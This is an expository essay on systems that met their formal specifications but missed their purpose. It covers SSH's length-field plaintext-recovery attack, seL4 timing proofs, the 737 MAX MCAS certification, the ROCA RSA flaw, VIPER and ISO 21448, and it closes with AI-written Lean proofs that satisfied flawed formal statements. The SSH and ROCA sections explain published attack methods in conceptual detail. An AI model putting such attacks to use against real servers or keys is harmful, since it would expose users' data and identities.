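SSH is the standard way to log in securely to a remote computer. In 2004, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre published a formal analysis of how it encrypts data. They showed that SSH as the standard defined it had a theoretical weakness that would let an attacker with enough control over the network tell which of two chosen messages someone had sent. They then proved that several slightly modified versions were secure. The proof covers only those versions, though people sometimes describe it as a proof that SSH itself is secure.

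In their model, the receiver gets a complete encrypted packet and returns either the message or a single error signal. A real SSH server receives data a little at a time and has to know where each packet ends. The packet's first four bytes give its length, a field the model omits. Because these bytes are encrypted, the server decrypts the start of the packet, reads the length and waits for the rest. It can check for tampering only after the rest arrives.

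Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), used the wait to recover parts of encrypted messages. SSH usually encrypted data in blocks, in a mode called CBC. To decrypt a block c, the receiver applies a function D, which requires the secret key, and combines the result with the previous encrypted block using exclusive or:

message block = previous encrypted block ⊕ D(c)

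The attacker records an encrypted block c from earlier in the connection and sends it again as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it, but now combines D(c) with a different previous block. Write a for the block that came before c originally, b for the one that comes before it now, m for the original message block and m′ for what the server gets this time. Then m = a ⊕ D(c) and m′ = b ⊕ D(c), so

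m = a ⊕ b ⊕ m′

The attacker has seen a and b on the network, so anything that reveals m′ also reveals m. With four-bit blocks, if a is 1010, b is 0110 and m′ is 0001, then m is 1101.

The server leaks the first 32 bits of m′ because it treats them as a length. The attacker sends random data one block at a time until the server reports that the packet has failed its tampering check. The amount of data sent by then reveals the length.

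OpenSSH and its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH installations. OpenSSH applied two checks to the length before waiting for the rest of the packet. It rejected any length above 2¹⁸, and it required the packet to fill a whole number of blocks. A random 32-bit number passes the first check only if its first 14 bits are zero, a chance of about 1 in 16,384 (2⁻¹⁴). OpenSSH reacted differently when the second check failed, so an attacker could tell that the first had passed and learn 14 bits of the message. With 16-byte blocks, the chance of passing both checks was about 1 in 262,144 (2⁻¹⁸). If both passed, the attacker could go on to learn 32 bits.

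These are poor odds for a single attempt, and a failed attempt ends the connection. But some programs reconnect automatically and may send the same password in the same position each time. Albrecht and colleagues calculate that an attacker could then recover 32 bits with at most 2¹⁴ + 2⁴ = 16,400 connections. In their experiments, the 14-bit attack succeeded several times on an ordinary OpenSSH server. The 32-bit attack succeeded only on a server they had altered to make the first check easier to pass.

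Only the checks, which the standard recommended to stop attackers from overloading servers, kept the attack's odds of success low. Without them, the attack would succeed every time, though the attacker would have to send about two gigabytes of data on average.

OpenSSH used the original design, not one of the versions that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure. But Albrecht and colleagues show that the attack would also work on one of the proved versions, SSH-$NPC, if someone built it by extending OpenSSH in the obvious way. Against that version, an attacker could even tell two chosen messages apart with certainty, which the proof was supposed to rule out. One message makes the server report an error immediately, and the other makes it wait.

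Paterson and Watson (2010) write in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. The theorem still holds for a receiver that gets whole packets, but no SSH server works that way.

### What richer models cost

A defender of formal methods can reply that these omissions are faults of particular models, and that researchers can add whatever is missing. Researchers have done so for timing, erased secrets and split packets, but the effort required has varied a great deal.

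SSH was the easiest to fix. Within about a year of the attack, Paterson and Watson had proved that SSH is secure in a model where encrypted data arrives in fragments, provided it uses counter mode instead of CBC. In counter mode, the keystream depends on a block's position in the connection, so an attacker who moves a block and sees how it decrypts there learns nothing about its original contents. OpenSSH already supported counter mode, and version 5.2 made it the preferred choice, but not every SSH program could use it.

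The alternatives had drawbacks. OpenSSH's first patch gave both length checks the same error message, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. Sending the length unencrypted would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have shown eavesdroppers the size of every packet and made servers easier to overload.

For compilers, D'Silva and colleagues argue that the existing proof techniques are good enough and that only the model of the machine needs more detail. But the added detail can make checking much harder. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) compared two checks on a program after a compiler has deleted dead stores. An algorithm can check that the program still gives the same results in polynomial time, which is reasonably fast. Checking whether the deletion has introduced a new leak is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always do it. Even for programs with a finite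 number of states, this check is PSPACE-hard, which makes a fast algorithm very unlikely.

Deng and Namjoshi get around this with an algorithm that decides which dead stores to delete. They proved that it never introduces a leak, but because it is approximate, it may keep some stores that would have been safe to remove. They also found that several other optimisations need no extra work because their security follows from their correctness. The crude alternative is to switch off all optimisation and make the compiled program follow the source step by step, which D'Silva and colleagues say can make it about five times slower.

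seL4 has been by far the most expensive of the three. Its developers at first thought that proving the absence of timing channels was infeasible, partly because nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly how long an instruction takes on a modern chip. Heiser and colleagues later saw that a proof doesn't need to know. Let h be all the hardware state that can affect Low's speed, and let f(h) be the time that Low's next step takes. If h₀ is that state when High's secret bit is 0 and h₁ is the state when it is 1, then

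h₀ = h₁ implies f(h₀) = f(h₁)

whatever the function f is. It is therefore enough to prove that High's secret never affects h.

The kernel has to do more work to make that true. Ge, Yarom and colleagues designed the mechanisms for this and tested them in seL4, in *Time Protection* (2018). Each program gets its own section of the larger caches. When the kernel switches from one program to another, it resets the smaller caches and the branch predictor to a fixed state. The reset takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

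Ordinary Intel-type and Arm processors had no instruction that resets everything. Engineers at ETH Zurich added one, called fence.t, to an open-source processor, using 0.4% more silicon. Buckley and colleagues took their measurements on this processor. When they gave each program its own copy of the kernel, the channel's capacity fell from 9.6 to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, which is the level of sampling error.

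The proof also has to cover processors that reorder their memory accesses in ways outsiders cannot predict. Buckley and colleagues replaced the exact sequence of accesses with the set of all addresses that a step might touch, and proved their result for every possible sequence within that set. This model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it may allow behaviours the real system lacks but includes every one that can occur. If a kernel leaks no secrets in its ordinary model, stays within the current program's memory and switches programs correctly, then it also leaks none in the model with caches and a clock.

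In the earlier design, Ge and colleagues loaded some shared kernel data into the cache before each switch to put the cache into a known state. While working through the details, Buckley and colleagues found that this was a mistake, because no sequence of ordinary memory accesses can reliably produce that state.

Showing that seL4 meets the conditions has been slow. Its proofs run to well over a million lines, and hundreds of them relied on the fact that reading memory changes nothing. Those proofs broke once the model recorded every address touched, because each read then changed the record. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, counted more than 685 breakages after the team had already repaired others. The team has since switched to a method that uses a fixed set of addresses. In June 2026, the proof for seL4's abstract model was still in progress,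 and the proof for its C code was still to come. Funding also delayed the work, which stopped when a research grant ran out and restarted in 2025, according to the project page, Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*.

The planned theorem is also narrower than many users would want. It covers a single processor core and programs that are not allowed to communicate. Allowing even one-way messages is difficult. If S may write to a piece of shared memory and T may only read it, T's reading changes the cache's contents, and S can detect this by timing its own accesses. Sison reports that copying the data is slow, reserving part of the cache for it wastes space, and preloading the cache still leaks information. The team is now trying a processor that can clear individual sections of its largest cache.

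Even a finished proof would assume that the model includes all the hardware state that affects timing. Engineers can check this domain assumption against a chip's design, which makes it more useful than the old assumption that the model captured every channel. PlanV, a company in Munich, plans to verify the hardware for fence.t. Leaks through power use, temperature, sound and electromagnetic radiation would remain outside the model.

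## Certified systems that worked as approved: the 737 MAX and Infineon's security chips

seL4's developers publish a list of what their proofs leave out. Most of the machines people trust with their lives or their identities have no proof, only a certificate, and it is much harder to tell what a certificate leaves out.

### What a certificate establishes

A certificate applies to one version of a product, and most of the evidence for it comes from the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a variant of an aircraft dating from 1967. Under the rules for variants, Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes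 compliance as the result of a negotiation between manufacturer and regulator.

The result of a proof isn't negotiable, and anyone can run the checker again. A certifier can consider things nobody has formalised, such as whether a busy pilot will understand a warning, but must then use judgement to reach a verdict, and another team might judge the same documents differently. The rules may also miss something. The panel's chairman wrote that as systems grow more complex, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

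### MCAS and its single sensor

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS largely to get the 737 MAX certified. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, and without MCAS it might not have met the FAA's handling rules at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor's reading of this angle was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The first version worked only at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests had shown poor handling near a stall, Boeing approved a version that also worked at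 low speed and could move the stabilizer further.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. If that sensor read too high, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. If the pilots raised the nose and the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered it again. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS did this more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

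Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the electrical power to the stabilizer. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, it had activated because of the same faulty sensor, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for flight tests often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond. Boeing used the resulting four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so an unwanted activation would move it by

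4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

before the pilot responded, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. The panel cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event.

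In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot, helped by a colleague, dealt with an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic", which in aviation means multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. An engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that not all pilots would react in time and adopt that classification. Boeing kept the lower classification, "hazardous", based on the four-second reaction. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 mentioned the slow reaction and its result. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA, though no rule required Boeing to do so.

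The classification mattered because it set how rare the failure had to be. For a hazardous failure, the limit was a probability of 1 in 10 million, or 10⁻⁷. Boeing's analysis multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in a less usual part of its flight range at the time, which it took to be 10⁻³. The failure itself therefore needed a probability of only 10⁻⁴, because

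10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The panel noted that this was not a standard way to show compliance, and that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests. Both crashes happened within minutes of take-off, a phase every flight goes through.

Besides activating MCAS, a faulty sensor made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced false warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB, the American accident investigation board, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had considered an unwanted activation but had not tested how pilots would respond with all these alerts going off at once. In an NTSB statement, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced.

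In Jackson and Zave's terms, the false domain assumption was that pilots would promptly counter every unwanted activation. This assumption is less obvious than the assumed limit on Ariane 5's horizontal velocity because it concerns the users.

### Whether MCAS did what Boeing designed it to do

MCAS received a high reading and lowered the nose, as its detailed design required. That design included no comparison of the two sensors and no limit on how often MCAS could act. The investigations did not trace the crashes to a coding error in MCAS.

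Two of Boeing's broader requirements were that MCAS "shall not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and that it must not interfere with recovery from a dive. The committee concluded that MCAS violated both in the two accidents, and Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft accepted that it had put the aircraft into a dive from which the crews could not recover. MCAS followed its detailed logic but did not serve the purpose of that logic, so whether it met its specification depends on which document counts as the specification.

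Some of Boeing's engineers also seem to have misunderstood the logic. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor or whether there was "some checking that occurs". When a colleague asked in June 2016 what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, another replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", though it had no such protection. A week later, participants in a review meeting discussed a false high reading and decided that no redesign was needed. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected crews to manage repeated activations with familiar techniques.

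One part of the aircraft clearly did not match its certificate. The approved design included an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing learned of this in August 2017, more than a year before the first crash, and planned to fix it in 2020. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, but a working alert could have drawn attention to the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft before its last flight.

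It is also unsettled whether the FAA should have found the aircraft compliant. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, who found it "mind-boggling" that both the FAA and Boeing considered the certification compliant. His committee took this as evidence that the regulations were at fault. The international panel, however, reported that the fragmented documents made it difficult to assess whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance, and recommended that the FAA look again at three of the rules. The NTSB also pointed to an existing rule that required Boeing's analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive. If the analysis ignored most of them, the certifiers may have misapplied a reasonable rule.

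### What the FAA knew

The panel found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that different groups had received only fragments of information about it. The FAA's engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which inputs MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The review of changed parts excluded the angle-of-attack sensors because they were the same as on the previous model, although MCAS gave their failures a new and much worse effect. The FAA at first kept responsibility for MCAS's safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that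 oversaw it had 45.

The safety analysis also did not keep up with changes to the design. Boeing analysed revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C, because Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. Similarly, engineers had already classified the loss of one sensor combined with wrong readings from the other as catastrophic, so they treated it as the worst case and did not separately examine wrong readings from a single sensor.

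In March 2016, hours after approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. Pilots therefore could not have had expectations about MCAS itself, but they presumably expected an aircraft in normal flight not to dive. Boeing's requirements show that its designers wanted the same.

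Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". But the FAA itself convened the international panel, which reached similar conclusions about what the agency could have known.

Boeing's former chief engineer for the MAX, when asked whether the aircraft was safe when the FAA certified it, answered that by "certifying the aircraft, it has been determined as safe". But he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed these two points first among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. The revised software compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading.

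### Keys that worked and could be broken

The 737 MAX's certifiers lacked information about MCAS. A specialist laboratory had examined Infineon's security chips, and their weakness was in the mathematics.

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data. Each user has a public key, which includes a number N, and a private key, which depends on the two large primes p and q whose product is N. Multiplying p by q is easy, but recovering them from N is impractical if they are well chosen. Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that a software library from the German manufacturer Infineon chose them badly. The flaw is known as ROCA, after the paper's title.

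To find primes quickly on a small chip, the library considered only numbers of the form

p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a were random. A toy version with M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 shows the problem. An ordinary prime above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173.

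With k = 1, the method can produce the primes 210 + 17 = 227 and 210 + 83 = 293. The public number is 227 × 293 = 66,511, which leaves a remainder of 151 when divided by 210. That remainder is also on the list, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. Anyone can therefore test a public key for the flaw without knowing the primes. An ordinary key passes the test by chance one time in four in the toy version, but practically never with the real M.

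The same structure helps an attacker find the primes. The cryptographer Don Coppersmith showed in the 1990s that someone who knows roughly half the information in one prime can efficiently calculate the rest. An attacker can get that half by guessing the prime's remainder after division by a suitable factor of M. The remainder has to be a power of 65537, which leaves few enough possibilities to try one after another.

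Key size made a large difference to the cost, which Nemec and colleagues estimated for a single core of an ordinary processor:

| Key size | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | under 3 months | under 6 weeks |
| 2,048 bits | under 100 years | under 50 years |

An attacker can divide the work among many machines. On 1,000 cores, the worst case for a 2,048-bit key falls from a hundred years to about five weeks. That is too expensive to use against everybody but affordable against one valuable target. The test for the flaw takes microseconds, so an attacker would not waste effort on sound keys.

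The researchers estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. It was in chips made as early as 2012, according to the research group's page, CRoCS's *ROCA*. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017, before the public announcement in October. Dark Reading's *Factorization Bug Exposes Millions of Crypto Keys to ROCA Exploit* reported that 760,000 vulnerable keys had been confirmed by then, and that there might be a hundred or a thousand times as many.

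Estonia had the most to lose, because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents, access public services and vote online. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates for them, as anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) describes. Officials reported no evidence of identity theft. The known harm was disruption and the loss of a security guarantee.

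### A missed weakness or a gap in the security target?

The affected products included chips certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a security target, a document that sets out what the product does and which threats it resists. A laboratory evaluates the product against the target, and a national authority issues the certificate. In Infineon's case, the authority was Germany's information security agency, the BSI.

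In one sense, the chips did what they were supposed to do. The numbers they generated were prime, the keys had the right length, and encryption and signatures worked. PKCS #1, the usual standard for RSA, defines a valid key by properties like these and does not specify how unpredictable the primes must be. A security target that required only valid PKCS #1 keys would have the same weakness as the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, because it would omit the unpredictability that makes the keys useful.

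But security targets for such chips also claim protection against highly capable attackers, and the laboratory has to look for ways to break the product. A private key that an outsider can calculate from the public one violates that claim. Infineon said after the disclosure that the certification process had not discovered any mathematical weakness. ROCA is therefore mainly a case of evaluators failing to notice that the chips violated their security targets. The narrow definition of a valid key may have made the violation easier to miss, since the keys would have passed every functional test. A better-written requirement might not have helped much, because it is very hard to test that nobody can feasibly calculate the primes.

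### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

Certification relies heavily on judgement. The history of VIPER, a British microprocessor sold in the late 1980s, suggests that proof offers buyers a clearer promise only if they and the sellers agree on what "proof" means.

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor for safety-critical equipment. Manufacturers of ordinary microprocessors described the chips' instructions imprecisely and changed their internal design over the years. *Hardware integrity* (Cullyer, 2016), a 1980s paper that its publisher later put online, describes RSRE's aim as simple chips that "can be proved to be functionally correct".

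RSRE described VIPER at several levels, from the effect of each instruction at the top to the individual logic gates at the bottom. The aim was to prove that each level correctly carried out the one above, since the gates are guaranteed to follow the instruction set only if every link holds. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University completed a machine-checked proof of the first link, between the top two levels, but nobody ever finished the rest of the formal verification. The proof of the second link remained incomplete, and RSRE relied partly on informal argument and simulation for the remaining links.

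Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the technology, took legal action against the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of a proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case. Otherwise, a judge might have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. MacKenzie described the affair in *The fangs of the VIPER*, published in the journal *Nature* in 1991, the same year as the liquidation.

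Both sides' arguments had some merit. Mathematicians call an argument a proof when it convinces other experts, even if no machine has checked it, and RSRE had analysed VIPER far more carefully than was normal for a microprocessor. But "proved correct" was the chip's main attraction, and a buyer who knew about machine-checked proofs could reasonably have expected one that covered everything from the instructions to the gates. In the same year, the ministry issued an interim standard for safety-critical software that distinguished a formal proof, in which each step follows by strict rules, from a rigorous argument of the kind mathematicians publish, so suppliers could at least say which they were offering.

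The VIPER dispute was about the evidence, not a malfunction, so VIPER is not a case of a system that met its specification and then failed its users. It belongs with the libcrux dispute, where a module's published status also overstated what had been checked. Cohn pointed out in 1989 that even a finished proof would cover neither the physical chip nor its designers' intentions.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

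Car makers have tried to address poor specifications directly. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software bug. But a car that brakes for the shadow of a bridge may not be malfunctioning, because its camera and software may be working exactly as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

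The standard calls one cause of these hazards an "insufficiency of specification", meaning a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs. The term also covers a specification that leaves the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not watching the road because the car steers itself. The standard treats technical limits, such as a camera that cannot see through fog, as a separate cause.

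By this definition, the braking logic on Lufthansa 2904 had an insufficient specification, and a wet runway with a strong tailwind was the triggering condition. The 737 MAX fits the definition less well because a sensor was broken. If the plane had been a car, its engineers would have had to apply both standards, one to the sensor and the other to what MCAS did with the reading.

The method sorts driving situations into four groups:

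| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Known and safe | Known and hazardous |
| **Unknown** | Unknown and safe | Unknown and hazardous |

Engineers try to make both groups on the right as small as they reasonably can. They first write down what the function should do and where drivers will use it, then work out which of its behaviours could hurt someone and what could trigger them. For the car that brakes at shadows, they might add a radar to confirm what the camera sees, or restrict the function to certain roads. They then test the situations they know about, and look for unknown ones by driving long distances on real roads and running simulations with randomly varied conditions. They judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards after the car goes on sale.

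This can expose an insufficient specification in advance if somebody thinks of the triggering condition or happens to meet it in testing, but rare conditions are easy to miss. Suppose a dangerous situation arises on average once every million kilometres, independently of how far the car has already driven. The chance that a test of d million kilometres misses it is e⁻ᵈ. A 500,000-kilometre test would miss it about 61% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take 3 million kilometres.

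By the same formula, a manufacturer would need about 300 million kilometres of driving without a hazardous event to be 95% confident that such events happen less than once in 100 million kilometres. The result would apply only to the version of the software it tested and to roads and weather like those in the test. To recognise a hazardous event, the engineers would also need some idea of what the car should have done instead.

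Finding a hazard in advance is also not enough to prevent an accident. Boeing's engineers had asked about a faulty sensor and about pilots reacting slowly years before the first crash, so ISO 21448 would class both as known conditions. Boeing judged the risk acceptable. ISO 21448 requires a manufacturer to define and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, but it sets no universal limit.

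## AI systems that satisfied the formal statement and missed its purpose

People judged the evidence for the 737 MAX and Infineon's chips, but in mathematics computers can check the evidence, and AI increasingly produces it. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack balls, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

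Even when a proof checker's acceptance makes it unnecessary to read 13 million lines of proof, someone still has to read the theorem's statement. The statement is the specification, and the checker cannot confirm that it expresses what mathematicians meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

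People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, but the statement fits on one line. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and says that for every complex number s, if

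- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s ≠ 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second condition excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It has n + 1 where a textbook might have n, because n can be 0 in Lean. The third condition excludes 1, where ζ has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one there. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been false without the third condition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the wider project that produced the statement, which was to formalise the theory of zeta and related functions in Mathlib. The project also produced a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a classic result about prime numbers.

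The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was identical to Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

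The comparison matters because someone who changed the definition of ζ could prove a different theorem that looked the same on the page. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the proof matched the official copies byte for byte, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the whole proof on 64 processor threads.

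Computers did everything except the first check, which was whether the formal statement expressed the hypothesis. People had done most of that check before there was a proof, and few specifications in this history had so many informed readers. The statement is short and had been public for well over a year, and mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis says. The definitions behind the statement are much longer, but they belong to a library with more than 700 contributors, who use them for other work and would probably notice if ζ behaved oddly.

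### Statements that are hard to read

Other theorems have formal statements that are harder to check. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every such group (a basic building block in the theory of symmetry) appears on a certain list. To know what the Lean statement means, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them for unusual groups that Mathlib does not yet include. An AI wrote the library that contains these definitions. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had proved it.

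This is better evidence than it sounds, but only against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and unprovable. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and still provable.

For an open conjecture, even that evidence is missing. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. If an AI proved that statement, the proof might settle the conjecture or might only rely on a mistake in the definitions, and people would have to read all those lines to find out which.

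Sometimes the formal statement is plainly a different theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who hears that a paper comes with Lean code may assume that a computer has checked the main result, much as a buyer might have assumed that VIPER's proof covered the whole chip.

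### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev of Harmonic gave problem 124 to Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, which produced a complete Lean proof within hours. The proof was correct, but the problem it solved was easier than the one Erdős had originally posed.

The problem starts with some whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3. If the bases are d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, they must satisfy

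1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can every sufficiently large number be written as a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once? For example, 100 = (27 + 3) + (64 + 4 + 1) + 1, where the first bracket contains powers of 3, the second contains powers of 4, and the final 1 is 7⁰.

There are two versions, as Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* sets out in Lean. In the easier one, the powers include d⁰ = 1, so every base contributes a 1. In the harder one, the sums can use only powers from dᵏ upwards, for some k of at least 1, and the bases must have no common factor. (Without the 1s, bases that were all even could make only even numbers.)

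The 1s make an enormous difference. List all the powers in ascending order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Suppose the entries so far add up to T and can make every total from 0 to T. If the next entry, N, is at most T + 1, then adding N to each of those totals gives every number from N to N + T, so there is still no gap. The totals therefore have no gaps if each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. This condition is called Brown's criterion.

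The condition on the bases guarantees it. The powers of d below dʲ add up to (dʲ − 1)/(d − 1). When N comes next on the list, the first unused power of each base is at least N, so the used powers of that base add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the bases gives

T ≥ (N − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)] ≥ N − 1

and so N ≤ T + 1. Every positive whole number can be made, not just the large ones, and the easier version is solved.

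The argument fails without the 1s. With three bases and k = 1, T is 3 smaller, so the same reasoning gives only N ≤ T + 4, which does not rule out gaps.

Bloom explained the history in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a record of a discussion among Lean users. Erdős posed the harder version with three co-authors in a 1996 paper, and posed the easier one on his own in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. Bloom accepted that Aristotle had solved a problem "asked by Erdős in at least one source", but the proof did not appear to apply to the harder version. He speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997, though he found it strange that the 1996 paper did not mention the easy solution. Terence Tao was more definite, writing that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis" (quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*).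 In May 2026, DeepMind's collection still listed no solution to the harder version.

In this case, a valid proof satisfied the formal statement but left open a harder question, published almost thirty years earlier, that people wanted answered. The statement matched the problem as Erdős wrote it in 1997, but his wording had probably lost part of the intent, so even a perfect translation into Lean could not have fixed the mismatch. The harm was slight. Some people thought an AI had achieved more than it had, and experts corrected them within hours.

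### Why provers find the flawed statements

Problem 124 was not the only such case. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal version. That error came from the translation into Lean, not from the source.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports 291 corrected statements in DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. It sorts the faults by origin: a bad translation of a precise problem, a problem that lacks detail, or a source whose wording does not match what its author meant. The collection's maintainers regularly run AI provers on it, partly because a surprisingly easy proof often exposes a bad statement. New faults keep appearing. *h1* (2026), which presents an AI prover, lists eight results from the collection, two of which needed their statements corrected before the AI proved them. One statement had used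 a graph instead of its complement, the graph that connects exactly the points the original does not.

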